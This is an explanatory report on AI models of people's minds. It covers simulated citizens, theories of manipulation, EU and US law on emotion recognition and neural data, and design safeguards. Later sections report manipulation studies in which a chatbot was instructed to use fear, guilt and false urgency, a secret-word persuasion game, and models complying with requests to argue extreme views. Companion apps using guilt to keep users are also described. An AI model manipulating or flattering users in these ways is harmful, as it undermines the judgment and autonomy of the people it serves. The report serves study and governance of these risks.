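An employer could ask simulated staff whether they would accept a new shift pattern, and a school could simulate how a pupil would respond to a punishment. For governments, *Too Open for Opinion* (2025) describes "democratic proxy citizens", language models that represent people in civic processes, forecast votes on new proposals and fill in for people who don't take part. Such simulations are appealing because real consultations are slow and often attract an unrepresentative group.

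Simulations aren't yet good enough to stand in for the public. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) finds that simulated audiences can suggest questions the public might ask, such as what a project will cost, but that nobody has shown they reproduce the breadth of real people's preferences. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested simulated deliberation using profiles of participants in a real South Korean deliberation about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Each profile included the participant's age, sex, province, occupation, party and first survey answer. The paper concludes that its results are evidence against replacing the public with simulated participants in policy decisions.

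The main objection to simulated consent is that it takes away people's power to decide, and better simulations would not change that. If a pollster could predict an election perfectly, cancelling the vote would still stop citizens from choosing who governs them. People at a real meeting can also change one another's minds or propose options the organisers never thought to simulate. A government that dislikes a simulated answer can adjust the prompt and rerun the simulation, which is much harder to do with a real public.

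Asking people to comment on a finished simulation may not be enough. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) distinguishes consultative participation, where a community only gives feedback, from constitutive participation, where the community helps decide which scenarios to run, whose behaviour to model and which outcomes to measure. For example, a simulation of a new bus route that measures only journey times has already left out the main concern of residents who care most about noise.

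The same problem arises with a single person. A surgeon who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. When a patient is unconscious, relatives have to guess what the patient would want, and an accurate digital twin of the patient might help them. Bonagiri and colleagues leave open how to govern such cases.

There is little evidence so far that governments are replacing consultation with simulation. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises a joint study with the OECD of 50 uses of AI in citizen participation in 22 countries. Simulation is one of nine types of use in the study, but the most widespread are analysing citizens' comments, answering their questions and translating, which mostly help governments hear from real people.

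### What is wrong with influence that leaves someone content

Suppose Diego's clinic messages him about a medicine he needs when he is least likely to think it over. He takes the medicine because of that timing, and is glad he did. It isn't obvious what he has lost.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. On their account, Diego has lost control over his decision because the clinic arranged for him not to weigh the reasons, though he thinks he did. Their definition fits covert profiling better than it fits guilt-tripping, which can be manipulative even when the target sees what is happening.

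Other philosophers therefore define manipulation differently. Robert Noggle describes it as trying to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that are wrong by the manipulator's own standards, such as guilt when the manipulator knows the person has nothing to feel guilty about. Michael Klenk calls manipulation careless, because manipulators want their influence to work and don't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons. Klenk's account applies directly to a search for the message with the highest predicted effect. Such a search may select a sound argument, but it would select a misleading one that scored higher. A developer can change this by restricting the search to messages that explain relevant reasons.

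Diego's satisfaction is also weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If the clinic can influence how he feels about his treatment, it can influence whether he is satisfied with it. Even if the clinic has always acted in his interest, he now depends on its goodwill. A new owner could use the same model to sell him treatments he doesn't need.

Someone who cares only about consequences can agree with much of this argument, because a clinic that bypasses patients' judgment whenever it expects to do good will sometimes be mistaken, and patients who find out may stop trusting it. But a consequentialist would have to approve of a single intervention that was secret, beneficial and perfectly safe, while someone who values autonomy for its own sake would still object.

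The reaction to Facebook's emotional contagion experiment suggests that many people care about the process, even when the effect on any one user is tiny. *Algorithmic Psychometrics* (Stark, 2018) reports that Jeffrey Hancock, one of the researchers, described users' reaction as "you can't mess with my emotions". Some users also worried about outcomes, because the experiment might have hidden an important event in a friend's life.

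The two courts in RTM's case disagreed about consent in a similar way. The trial judge accepted that people may choose to tick a box without reading the terms, but found that RTM's craving to gamble had compromised his ability to make that choice. The Court of Appeal held that consent depends on what the customer did and on the information and choices the company offered, not on what was in the customer's mind. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies would face legal risk even with the best-designed process. The rule is workable for a business that knows little about its customers. It seems less fair when a company constantly updates hundreds of facts about each of them, but the court also rejected the idea that a company's knowledge of a customer's vulnerability affects whether consent is valid.

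### Cognitive liberty and its critics

Cognitive liberty is the proposed right to control one's own mental processes. Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire, who coined the term, meant it to protect people from unwanted interference with their minds and from bans on altering their own minds, for example with drugs or brain technology. The legal scholar Nita Farahany argues that people need such protection as technology becomes able to access memories and other mental activity. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel have proposed a criminal offence of severely interfering with someone's mental integrity by undermining their mental control or exploiting an existing weakness. This might cover deliberately sending casino offers to people with a gambling disorder, but it would not cover an ordinary campaign leaflet.

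One objection is that all influence shapes minds. Parents, teachers and novelists shape them too, and a good friend knows when to raise a difficult subject. Defenders of cognitive liberty can reply that a friend usually acts openly, can explain why they chose that moment and can be influenced in return, none of which is true of a company with a secret model of Diego. But these are differences of degree, so it is hard to say where a legal right should begin.

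Another objection is that existing rights to freedom of thought, privacy and data protection are enough. Bonagiri and colleagues reply that Diego may let a clinic use his data without realising that the clinic will simulate his reactions. He may also struggle to correct an inference if there is no readable record of it. These are gaps in data protection, but lawmakers could fill them without creating a new human right.

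Critics may also say that these warnings exaggerate what weak technology can do by taking companies' claims at face value. The small benefit from tailoring political messages supports this objection. *Labels and Emotions Machine Learning's Scientific Objects* similarly argues that judging how people should use emotion recognition first requires confidence that it is scientifically sound. The objection works well against predictions of mass mind control but less well against the other harms, because an employer who believes a useless emotion detector can still dismiss someone because of its output.

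### Narrower opinions and political control

If millions of people take advice from the same few models, their opinions might become more alike. In the simplest version of the averaging model described earlier, if everyone moves a tenth of the way towards the same answer, the spread of opinions shrinks by a tenth. After ten rounds, about 35% of the original spread remains.

The evidence for this effect concerns people's writing rather than their political or moral views. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (Gesnot, 2025) summarises one study in which stories written with AI help were more similar to each other than those written without it, although individual writers could become more creative. In another, suggestions from a Western language model made Indian writers' style more Western. Flattering chatbots could even have the opposite effect on opinions by making each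 user more confident in an existing view.

Simulated publics could narrow debate in another way. If parties test policies on a set of synthetic voters that leaves out unusual opinions, they may never develop policies that appeal to people who hold those opinions. Real voters would then have fewer policies to choose from, even though their opinions hadn't changed. This is a projection, since nobody has measured such an effect on party platforms.

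The documented cases of political control, such as the Chinese systems described earlier, involve monitoring people rather than changing what they believe. But a government can prevent a protest without persuading the public if it can identify and detain the organisers. It may not even need an accurate model. People who think the authorities can predict dissent may keep quiet, and a government that doesn't mind detaining innocent people has little reason to worry about false alarms.

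## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Few laws deal directly with modelling a person's mind. Bonagiri and colleagues note that existing rules mainly govern how organisations process data, make automated decisions and let software act. A therapist who starts treating Diego as unmotivated because a model labelled him that way hasn't made an automated decision, and may have processed his data lawfully.

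### Three bans in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to limiting such models directly. Three of its bans are relevant, and each has several elements, all of which a regulator must prove.

| Practice | What a regulator must establish | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision; people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have; significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | Lawful persuasion; lawful medical treatment |
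| Exploiting vulnerability | An AI system exploits a weakness due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation; this materially distorts behaviour; significant harm follows or is reasonably likely | Lawful services that support vulnerable people |
| Emotion recognition | An AI system infers someone's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets these elements. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

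A company can break the manipulation ban without intending to manipulate anyone. The Commission's example is a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback, much as chatbots can learn flattery. Regulators will normally ask whether a technique would impair the judgement of an average member of the targeted group. When a system personalises its manipulation, they can instead ask how the manipulation affects a particular person, which makes the ban easier to apply to a digital twin.

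Significant harm is probably the hardest element to establish. The Commission looks at how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In one of its examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because the discomfort is temporary and the users' health improves. The same reasoning would probably protect Diego's clinic if it timed messages about his medicine to catch him off guard. Process harm alone therefore doesn't trigger the ban, which is aimed at outcome harm.

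The ban may also fail to cover small losses spread over many people. If an app manipulates ten million users into spending €2 each, the company gains €20 million, but the Commission says that the effect on each individual must be material and significant for the ban to apply.

The ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't require proof that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the people it protects may already have less of that ability. It covers temporary situations such as unemployment or heavy debt, so it could apply to a lender that uses AI to find desperate people and offer them ruinous loans. It doesn't cover loneliness, which the Commission considers something anyone may experience. A company that exploits lonely people could still break the manipulation ban, but a regulator would have to prove more, including that their ability to make an informed decision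 was impaired.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

The ban on emotion recognition is much easier to enforce, since nobody has to prove harm. It covers job applicants and prospective students as well as employees and pupils. It stops a call centre from using software to detect anger in its employees' voices, but not in its customers' voices. Where the ban applies, software may still detect that someone is smiling, but may not infer that the person is happy.

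The exemptions are narrow. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so a system may warn a driver who is getting tired. An employer may measure stress where a lapse would be dangerous, such as around hazardous chemicals, but can't use the data to assess performance. Monitoring staff for burnout or depression remains illegal, even if the employer wants to help.

The European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, which include faces, voices, typing rhythm and EEG brain recordings. On this reading, the ban stops an employer from inferring an employee's mood from how she types, but not from what she writes. The Commission takes this limit from the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. The wording of the ban doesn't include it, and a court could disagree.

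The distinction between inferring emotion from text and inferring it from the body makes little sense as a way to protect people from bad inferences, because language models also often misjudge what writers feel, and employers can collect messages more easily than video. It makes more sense as protection against bodily surveillance, because employees can choose their words more easily than they can control their faces.

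### Dates and enforcement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. It did not change the three bans, but added two more, on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives the amended dates for the bans, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives those for high-risk systems.

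| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| The three bans above | 2 February 2025 |
| Enforcement of those bans | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties to tell people they are dealing with AI or with emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| The two new bans | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

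Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus didn't postpone the transparency duties. Emotion recognition outside work and education counts as high-risk. A shop that uses it must already tell customers, but the stricter requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, won't apply until the end of 2027.

The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement has started slowly. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the official list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 in March 2026. Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections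 for banned practices, in industries including telemarketing.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) reviewed the list of bans. It examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database compiled mostly from news reports. The only potential gap it identified in the bans was sexual deepfakes. The Commission decided to keep monitoring companion and therapy chatbots, addictive design, and emotion recognition in areas such as migration. News reports are a poor way to find covert manipulation, though, because people who don't notice it can't tell a journalist about it.

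### What data protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an organisation processes information about an identifiable person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice the AI Act does not ban may still break the GDPR.

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only on limited grounds, such as explicit consent. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that these categories include sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data, such as a person's sexual orientation from the name of their spouse. In 2023 it added that the information doesn't have to be correct. The rule therefore applies to a campaign that infers a voter's politics from "likes", even if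 its model is often wrong.

The GDPR's special categories of data don't include ordinary emotions. A record that Diego has depression is health data, but a record that he was annoyed on Tuesday probably isn't. The GDPR treats biometric data as a special category only when an organisation uses it to identify someone. The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition, so a camera that estimates shoppers' moods without identifying anyone may fall under the Act's rules on emotion recognition but outside the GDPR's strictest rules.

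People also have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling helps people whose bank follows a score almost automatically, but it helps Diego less because his therapist considers the model's prediction along with everything else before deciding.

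### Consent to data use and consent to being modelled

Diego may agree to let his clinic keep transcripts so that his therapist can remember what he said. Using them to simulate how he would react to being shamed serves a different purpose and carries different risks. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, so a general agreement to "personalised care" shouldn't cover it. But the clinic may not need his consent, because the GDPR also allows health professionals to process health data when treatment requires it, though it is debatable whether treatment requires a simulation.

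Diego's consent also covers only his own data. A clinic that has learned from 10,000 other patients how sleep, age and missed calls relate to shame may need only those three facts about him to predict how ashamed he feels. Even if he refused to share his therapy transcripts, the clinic could still build a fairly detailed model of him. The other patients agreed to share information about themselves, but what the clinic learned from them affects him.

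Diego can ask for a copy of his data and have errors corrected. That works for a wrong date of birth, but it is much harder to correct a prediction that he would stop treatment if his family became involved, because nothing has happened yet that could prove it wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that he should at least be able to find out whether the clinic runs simulations, what data they use and who sees the results. They also want the clinic to get new consent, and to justify and review the new use, before the model can inform an insurer's decisions.

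### Laws on neural data

Several governments have decided that brain data needs its own protection. They define this data differently, and their definitions determine which models the laws cover.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Does it cover a mood inferred from messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Chile, constitutional amendment (2021) | Brain activity and information from it | No |
| Colorado (2024) | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system, if used to identify someone | No |
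| California (2024) | The same measurements, whether or not they identify anyone, but nothing inferred from non-neural information | No |
| Montana (2025) | Similar measurements, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | No |
| Connecticut (2025) | Measurements of the central nervous system only | No |
| MIND Act (proposed in the US Senate, 2025) | Neural data, and related data such as eye movements or voice that can reveal mental states | Possibly, but it mainly orders a study |
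| UNESCO recommendation (2025) | Neural data, and some other data used to infer mental states | Partly, but it isn't binding |

The peripheral nervous system includes the nerves that control muscles, so a wristband that detects nerve signals in the arm could fall under California's law but not Connecticut's. Colorado's condition is odder, because the law may not apply to a company that uses a headset to learn what makes someone anxious but never uses the data to identify anyone.

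The MIND Act would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to study how companies use neural and related data and to recommend rules, but it would not immediately give people new rights. UNESCO's member states adopted its recommendation in November 2025, but governments still have to turn it into national law.

Chile has the best-known court case. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the constitutional amendment, bought a brain-recording headset from the American company Emotiv. He complained that the company kept his data and used it for research without adequate consent. In 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the Chilean authorities to examine the device. It ruled that accepting the product's terms did not amount to consent to research. This is close to the distinction Diego needs between sharing data and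 being modelled. But Girardi had worn a sensor on his head, and the amendment probably wouldn't help someone whose phone company infers the same mental states from how he uses apps.

Most neural data laws don't cover the most widely used models, such as emotion detectors, digital twins and companion chatbots, because these models don't need brain recordings. General privacy laws sometimes cover them. California's, for example, treats inferences about a consumer's "psychological trends" and attitudes as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile, and consumers can ask to see them. But the state doesn't give these inferences the extra protection it gives neural data, even though a record of someone's messages may reveal far more about their thoughts than a consumer headset can.

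### Rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have written more specific rules for chatbots that form emotional relationships with users.

| Place | Date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York | In force since November 2025 | Tell users that they aren't talking to a human, and repeat this every three hours; detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services |
| California | In force since January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; publish a protocol for suicidal thoughts; remind known minors to take a break every three hours; protect them from sexual content |
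| China | Draft published in December 2025 | Remind users after two hours of continuous use; step in when users show extreme emotion or dependence; let users leave easily; obtain guardians' consent before offering minors emotional companionship |

California lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. An early version of California's bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages compulsive use, but legislators removed that part. Both laws mainly cover disclosure and emergencies, so a companion app can comply and still use guilt to stop a user from leaving, as some apps did in De Freitas and colleagues' audit.

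China's draft went further, prohibiting companies from designing a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. This addresses the business model more directly, but the draft also requires companies to assess users' emotions and dependence. New York's duty to detect suicidal thoughts creates a milder version of the same problem. A company must look for distress to respond to it, and the resulting record could help the company choose when to offer a paid upgrade. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by prohibiting companies from using safety data for anything else, as the European Commission does in its guidelines on emotion recognition for safety at work.

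### An advertisement chosen by predicted brain response

Suppose a drinks company uses an encoding model to pick the advertisement predicted to cause the most activity in a reward region of the brain, then shows it to everyone. Neural data laws protect the volunteers whose scans trained the model, but not the viewers, because nobody has measured their brains. If the company uses no information about individual viewers, the GDPR doesn't protect them either.

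The AI Act's manipulation ban would apply only if the advertisement used a prohibited technique and was likely to cause significant harm, which is hard to argue for an ordinary soft drink. EU consumer law has no such harm threshold, but it would prohibit the advertisement only if it were misleading or unfair in some other way. The FTC would also need to find an unfair or deceptive practice. So probably no rule stops the company from choosing its advertisement this way. This gap doesn't seem urgent while the predictions remain so poor at identifying what people will watch or buy.

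If the company instead measures viewers with a headset and adjusts the advertisement to each of them, several of the state neural data laws could apply. So could the GDPR and the AI Act's duty to tell people about emotion recognition.

### A campaign's model of a voter

Campaigns that target voters online in the EU face much stricter rules. According to the European Commission, the EU's regulation on political advertising allows targeting with personal data only if the campaign collected the data from the voters themselves and has their explicit consent. The regulation also bans profiling with special categories of data, which include political opinions. A campaign would break these rules if it targeted online advertisements using a model that infers voters' politics from purchased data. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU in response to the regulation, which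 took effect in 2025.

The regulation's targeting rules don't cover a canvasser who consults the same model before knocking on a door, but the GDPR does. The AI Act bans systems that infer political opinions from biometric data, such as a voter's face, but not those that infer them from social media activity. Synthetic respondents that a campaign builds from census statistics may fall outside all of these rules, because none of them is a real person.

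American campaigns have far more freedom. California's privacy law, for example, applies to for-profit businesses, which most campaigns are not. The US Constitution also strongly protects political speech, so a law against tailoring truthful political messages to individuals would probably face a serious challenge in court.

### A chatbot that adapts to sadness

A chatbot detects sadness in a user's messages and responds more warmly, which keeps the user talking for another hour. Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, this isn't emotion recognition, because the chatbot works from text. If it analysed the user's voice instead, it would count as high-risk, and the company would already have to tell users that the chatbot was inferring their emotions.

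The manipulation ban could apply if a chatbot made users dependent in a way likely to cause serious psychological harm. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that encourages addiction-like behaviour, but says the ban does not cover a humanlike companion that merely makes users more engaged. A regulator would have to decide which description fits. Most of the evidence on loneliness so far shows small or uncertain effects.

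In New York and California, the company would have to tell the user they were talking to AI and respond to suicidal thoughts. Neither state's companion law would stop it from using the user's ordinary sadness to extend the conversation. This gap matters more than the one for brain-based advertising, because companion chatbots work well enough to keep people talking and millions of people use them.

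### The case for and against neurorights

Some scientists and lawyers want to close such gaps with new human rights, often called "neurorights". In 2017 Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The last would protect a person's sense of identity from unwanted changes. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste has led a campaign for a similar list, which influenced Chile's amendment.

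Supporters argue that brain data can reveal things a person has never expressed and may not know, so a company shouldn't obtain it through terms that nobody reads. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste co-founded, found in 2024 that 29 of 30 companies selling brain-recording devices to consumers had access to users' neural data with no meaningful limits. A constitutional right can also apply to technologies that a legislature didn't foresee, and is harder for the next government to repeal.

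Critics such as Christoph Bublitz reply that courts should develop the existing rights to freedom of thought and privacy before anyone adds new ones. New rights could weaken the existing ones by implying that those don't protect the mind. Terms such as "psychological continuity" are also vague. Successful treatment for depression changes how people see themselves, so a right to psychological continuity would have to distinguish treatment from interference.

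The critics seem correct that a right limited to brain data would protect too little, since it would leave out most cognitive digital twins. But general rights to privacy and freedom of thought leave unclear whether a company may test messages on a model of Diego. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt have proposed a more specific remedy, a right to reasonable inferences. It would require a company making high-risk inferences about people to explain why the data is relevant and show that the method is reliable.

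Such a right would apply equally to a brain scan, a voice recording and a text message. Many weak emotion detectors and personality scores would fail its reliability test, but a company with an accurate model of lonely people could easily pass. Protecting people from accurate models also requires limits on how they are used, such as a ban on timing sales offers to a customer's distress that applies whether or not a regulator can prove significant harm.

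## Safeguards in design, testing and use

A clinic or company can limit how it uses a model of a person without waiting for a law. At each step, from collecting signals to observing the result, it can do less or keep records that let someone else check what it did. Before releasing a chatbot, developers can also test whether it manipulates people.

### Collecting and keeping less

To know whether Diego's sleep has become irregular, his clinic needs only one number a week from his wristband, not a record of every night. The wristband could calculate that number and delete the recording, so anyone who stole the clinic's files would learn less about him. Kunz and colleagues tested a similar safeguard on a speech implant, a keyword lock that prevents the decoder from producing anything until the user unlocks it.

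Processing data on a person's device protects them from leaks more than from influence. An app that infers a user is lonely can still use that to time an offer, even if no data leaves the phone.

How easily a clinic can delete a model of a patient depends on how the developers built it. If Diego's twin consists of his records in the prompt of a general language model, it disappears when the clinic deletes every copy of those records. If the developers trained a single model on 10,000 patients, deleting his transcripts doesn't remove what the model learned from them. The surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without his transcripts, which is expensive.

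Collecting less data also makes some checks harder. A clinic can't find out whether its model works badly for poorer patients unless it knows which patients are poor. It could ask a sample of volunteers about their income and keep the answers out of the model.

### Stating and testing what a model infers

Bonagiri and colleagues want every high-risk twin to have a "system card", based on the model cards that AI developers already publish. The card would state which mental property the developers claim to model, how they measured it, how uncertain the results are and which uses they rule out. Developers with evidence that a system predicts missed appointments could say so, but they couldn't call the result "motivation".

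Tests should cover subgroups, because an average can hide a failure. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 80% of 900 patients with a regular phone contract, but for only 50% of 100 patients without one. Its overall accuracy is 77%, but it does no better than chance for the smaller group. Developers also need to repeat the tests, because a model that described Diego well during a crisis may describe him badly a year later. Bonagiri and colleagues add that developers should test whether staff trust the model too much.

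People also need a way to challenge what a model infers about them. Under the proposal, Diego could object that a prediction doesn't represent him or is out of date, without having to prove technically that the model is wrong. The clinic would still have to decide between his account and the prediction. Today's twins capture differences between individuals so poorly that his account should usually count for more.

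### Separate permissions and limits on goals

Bonagiri and colleagues propose dividing consent into seven permissions: collecting data, modelling the person's mind, simulating reactions, intervening, acting on the person's behalf, sharing with third parties and reusing the data for other purposes. Diego could then accept help with his treatment but refuse simulations involving his family. Maya could let her digital twin draft messages but not send them. People may tick seven boxes as carelessly as they now tick one, so it would help to leave simulation and intervention off by default.

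Permission to influence Diego doesn't settle what the system should try to achieve. Take the app that estimated he was lonely one evening, and suppose that its developers want to maximise use but add a rule against lowering his mood:

x* = argmax m(x), subject to b(x) ≥ 0

Here m(x) is the number of minutes he is expected to spend in the app after action x, and b(x) is the predicted change in his mood. The rule excludes the paid upgrade, which would lower his mood by one point. But the app would still choose the 40-minute conversation, which raises his mood by one point, over the call to his sister, which raises it by four. The developers have to change the goal to get the app to suggest the call. The rule also relies on the app's forecast of his mood, and a search tends to select actions whose harm the model underestimates.

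Logs would let an investigator reconstruct what happened. In Diego's case, they would show which data and model version the clinic used, how uncertain the prediction was, who reviewed it and whether Diego had a chance to respond. But a detailed record of which messages worked on him is ideal training data for a more manipulative system, so the clinic would have to restrict access to the logs too.

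Finally, Diego should be able to pause the model, narrow its use or switch it off. Bonagiri and colleagues distinguish this from retirement, in which the clinic permanently takes a model out of use because it is outdated, unsafe or unwanted. Medical record rules may still require the clinic to keep some of the underlying data.

The table lists their ten requirements for high-risk twins and compares each with existing practice.

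| Requirement | Closest existing practice | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Layered consent | "Dynamic consent" in biomedical research, which lets participants change their choices over time | Separate consent to modelling, simulation and influence |
| Limits on purpose | Data protection rules, access controls and contracts | Tags and reviews that stop a clinic from quietly reusing a twin |
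| Tests of validity | Academic tests of twins and emotion detectors | Required tests before a clinic or employer uses a twin |
| Audit logs | Ordinary software logs | Records of when staff relied on a simulation |
| Labels on a twin's actions | Laws that require some chatbots to disclose that they are AI | Labels showing whether Maya, her twin or both wrote a message |
| A way to contest | Rights to see and correct personal data | A right to dispute a simulated reaction |
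| Switching off and retirement | Rights to have data erased | Retirement of the model itself |
| Independent review | Ethics committees for research | Review of simulations that institutions run outside research |
| Access and refusal | Some public provision of assistive technology | Guaranteed access to useful twins, and care or work without one |
| Limits on institutional power | Few direct equivalents | Caps on how many powerful AI proxies an institution may use |

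Bonagiri and colleagues report no trial of these requirements on a working twin. Dynamic consent and model cards show that organisations can meet some of the requirements, but not that meeting all of them would prevent harm.

### Testing attempts and effects

A chatbot can try to manipulate people and fail, or change their minds without any obvious trick. Developers therefore measure how often it uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) separately from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy).

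Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either discussed it with the chatbot for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

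The researchers compared the groups with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Here p is the share of people who changed after talking to the chatbot, and q is the share who changed after reading the cards. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If 30% changed with the chatbot and 20% with the cards, the ratio would be 1.71.

Two versions of the chatbot had the same hidden goal, but one was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics and the other was told not to deceive anyone. A second AI model checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies and 8.8% of the other version's. Yet the two versions were about equally effective at changing opinions and behaviour on policy. In finance and health, the manipulative version was more effective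 on some measures.

People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. The chatbot may have used these appeals more on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they backfire. Either way, developers can't estimate a chatbot's influence by counting the tactics it uses.

The chatbot did best against the cards in finance and worst in health, where the version told not to deceive strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

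The efficacy measure counts every change of mind, including those that come from a good argument. The study also left out highly personalised influence, voice and companionship. A chatbot could therefore do well on this test and still be dangerous when it has a detailed model of a lonely user.

### Cheaper tests without people

Studies with people are slow, so developers also use simulated users, with one chatbot playing the person and another trying to influence it. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in real ones, probably because the simulated users behaved differently. Such tests can catch bad behaviour early, but they can't show whether a real person would have changed their mind.

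xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a narrower test, a game called MakeMeSay. The model has 15 turns to get another AI model to say a secret word without saying the word itself, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. Grok 4.20 won 8% of games, down from 13% for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model's persuasive abilities don't pose a significant risk. That is a lot to conclude from a word game against a small, older model, because tricking a chatbot into saying a word is very different from persuading someone to take out a loan.

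Another approach is to test whether a model will try to persuade when asked. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Such refusals guard against crude misuse, but they wouldn't stop a sender who asks for an ordinary sales message and uses a separate model of the recipient to decide when to send it.

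### What the companies' frameworks require

In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and the change is reasonably likely to add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderately strict security for such a model, because it expects the harm to develop slowly enough for society to respond.

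Google applied the threshold in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In a study of 610 people in Britain, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than cards did on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not significantly more effective. Google decided that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. That seems plausible, but a study of this size could easily miss a five-percentage-point difference between the two models. The later results from India are also a reason not to assume that British results apply elsewhere.

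OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks that the company tracks under its main safety framework. To be tracked, a risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

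The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a research category in the framework. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating it as a wider social and regulatory issue. There is a case for dropping persuasion, since it usually works slowly and its effects partly fade. But the framework's criteria are better suited to sudden disasters than to small harms to millions of people or serious harm to a few vulnerable ones.

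Regulation has since renewed attention to manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets graded levels of danger for the other three but not for manipulation, for which OpenAI prefers to monitor use after release. Monitoring can detect an influence campaign that no laboratory test would reproduce. It is less likely to catch a company manipulating its own customers one at a time, because each conversation may look like ordinary marketing.

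### Labels, warnings and training

Telling people that a message comes from AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by almost ten points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone believed them. Disclosure alone is weak protection, though people may still have a right to know when a message was written by AI.

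Warnings about targeting have also had disappointing results. Fabio Carrella and colleagues found in 2025 that political advertisements matched to people's personalities kept their persuasive advantage even when people were warned about the targeting. A more encouraging earlier study by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found that answering a short questionnaire about their own personality made people up to 26 percentage points better at identifying advertisements aimed at them. However, people who recognise a targeted advertisement may still be persuaded by it.

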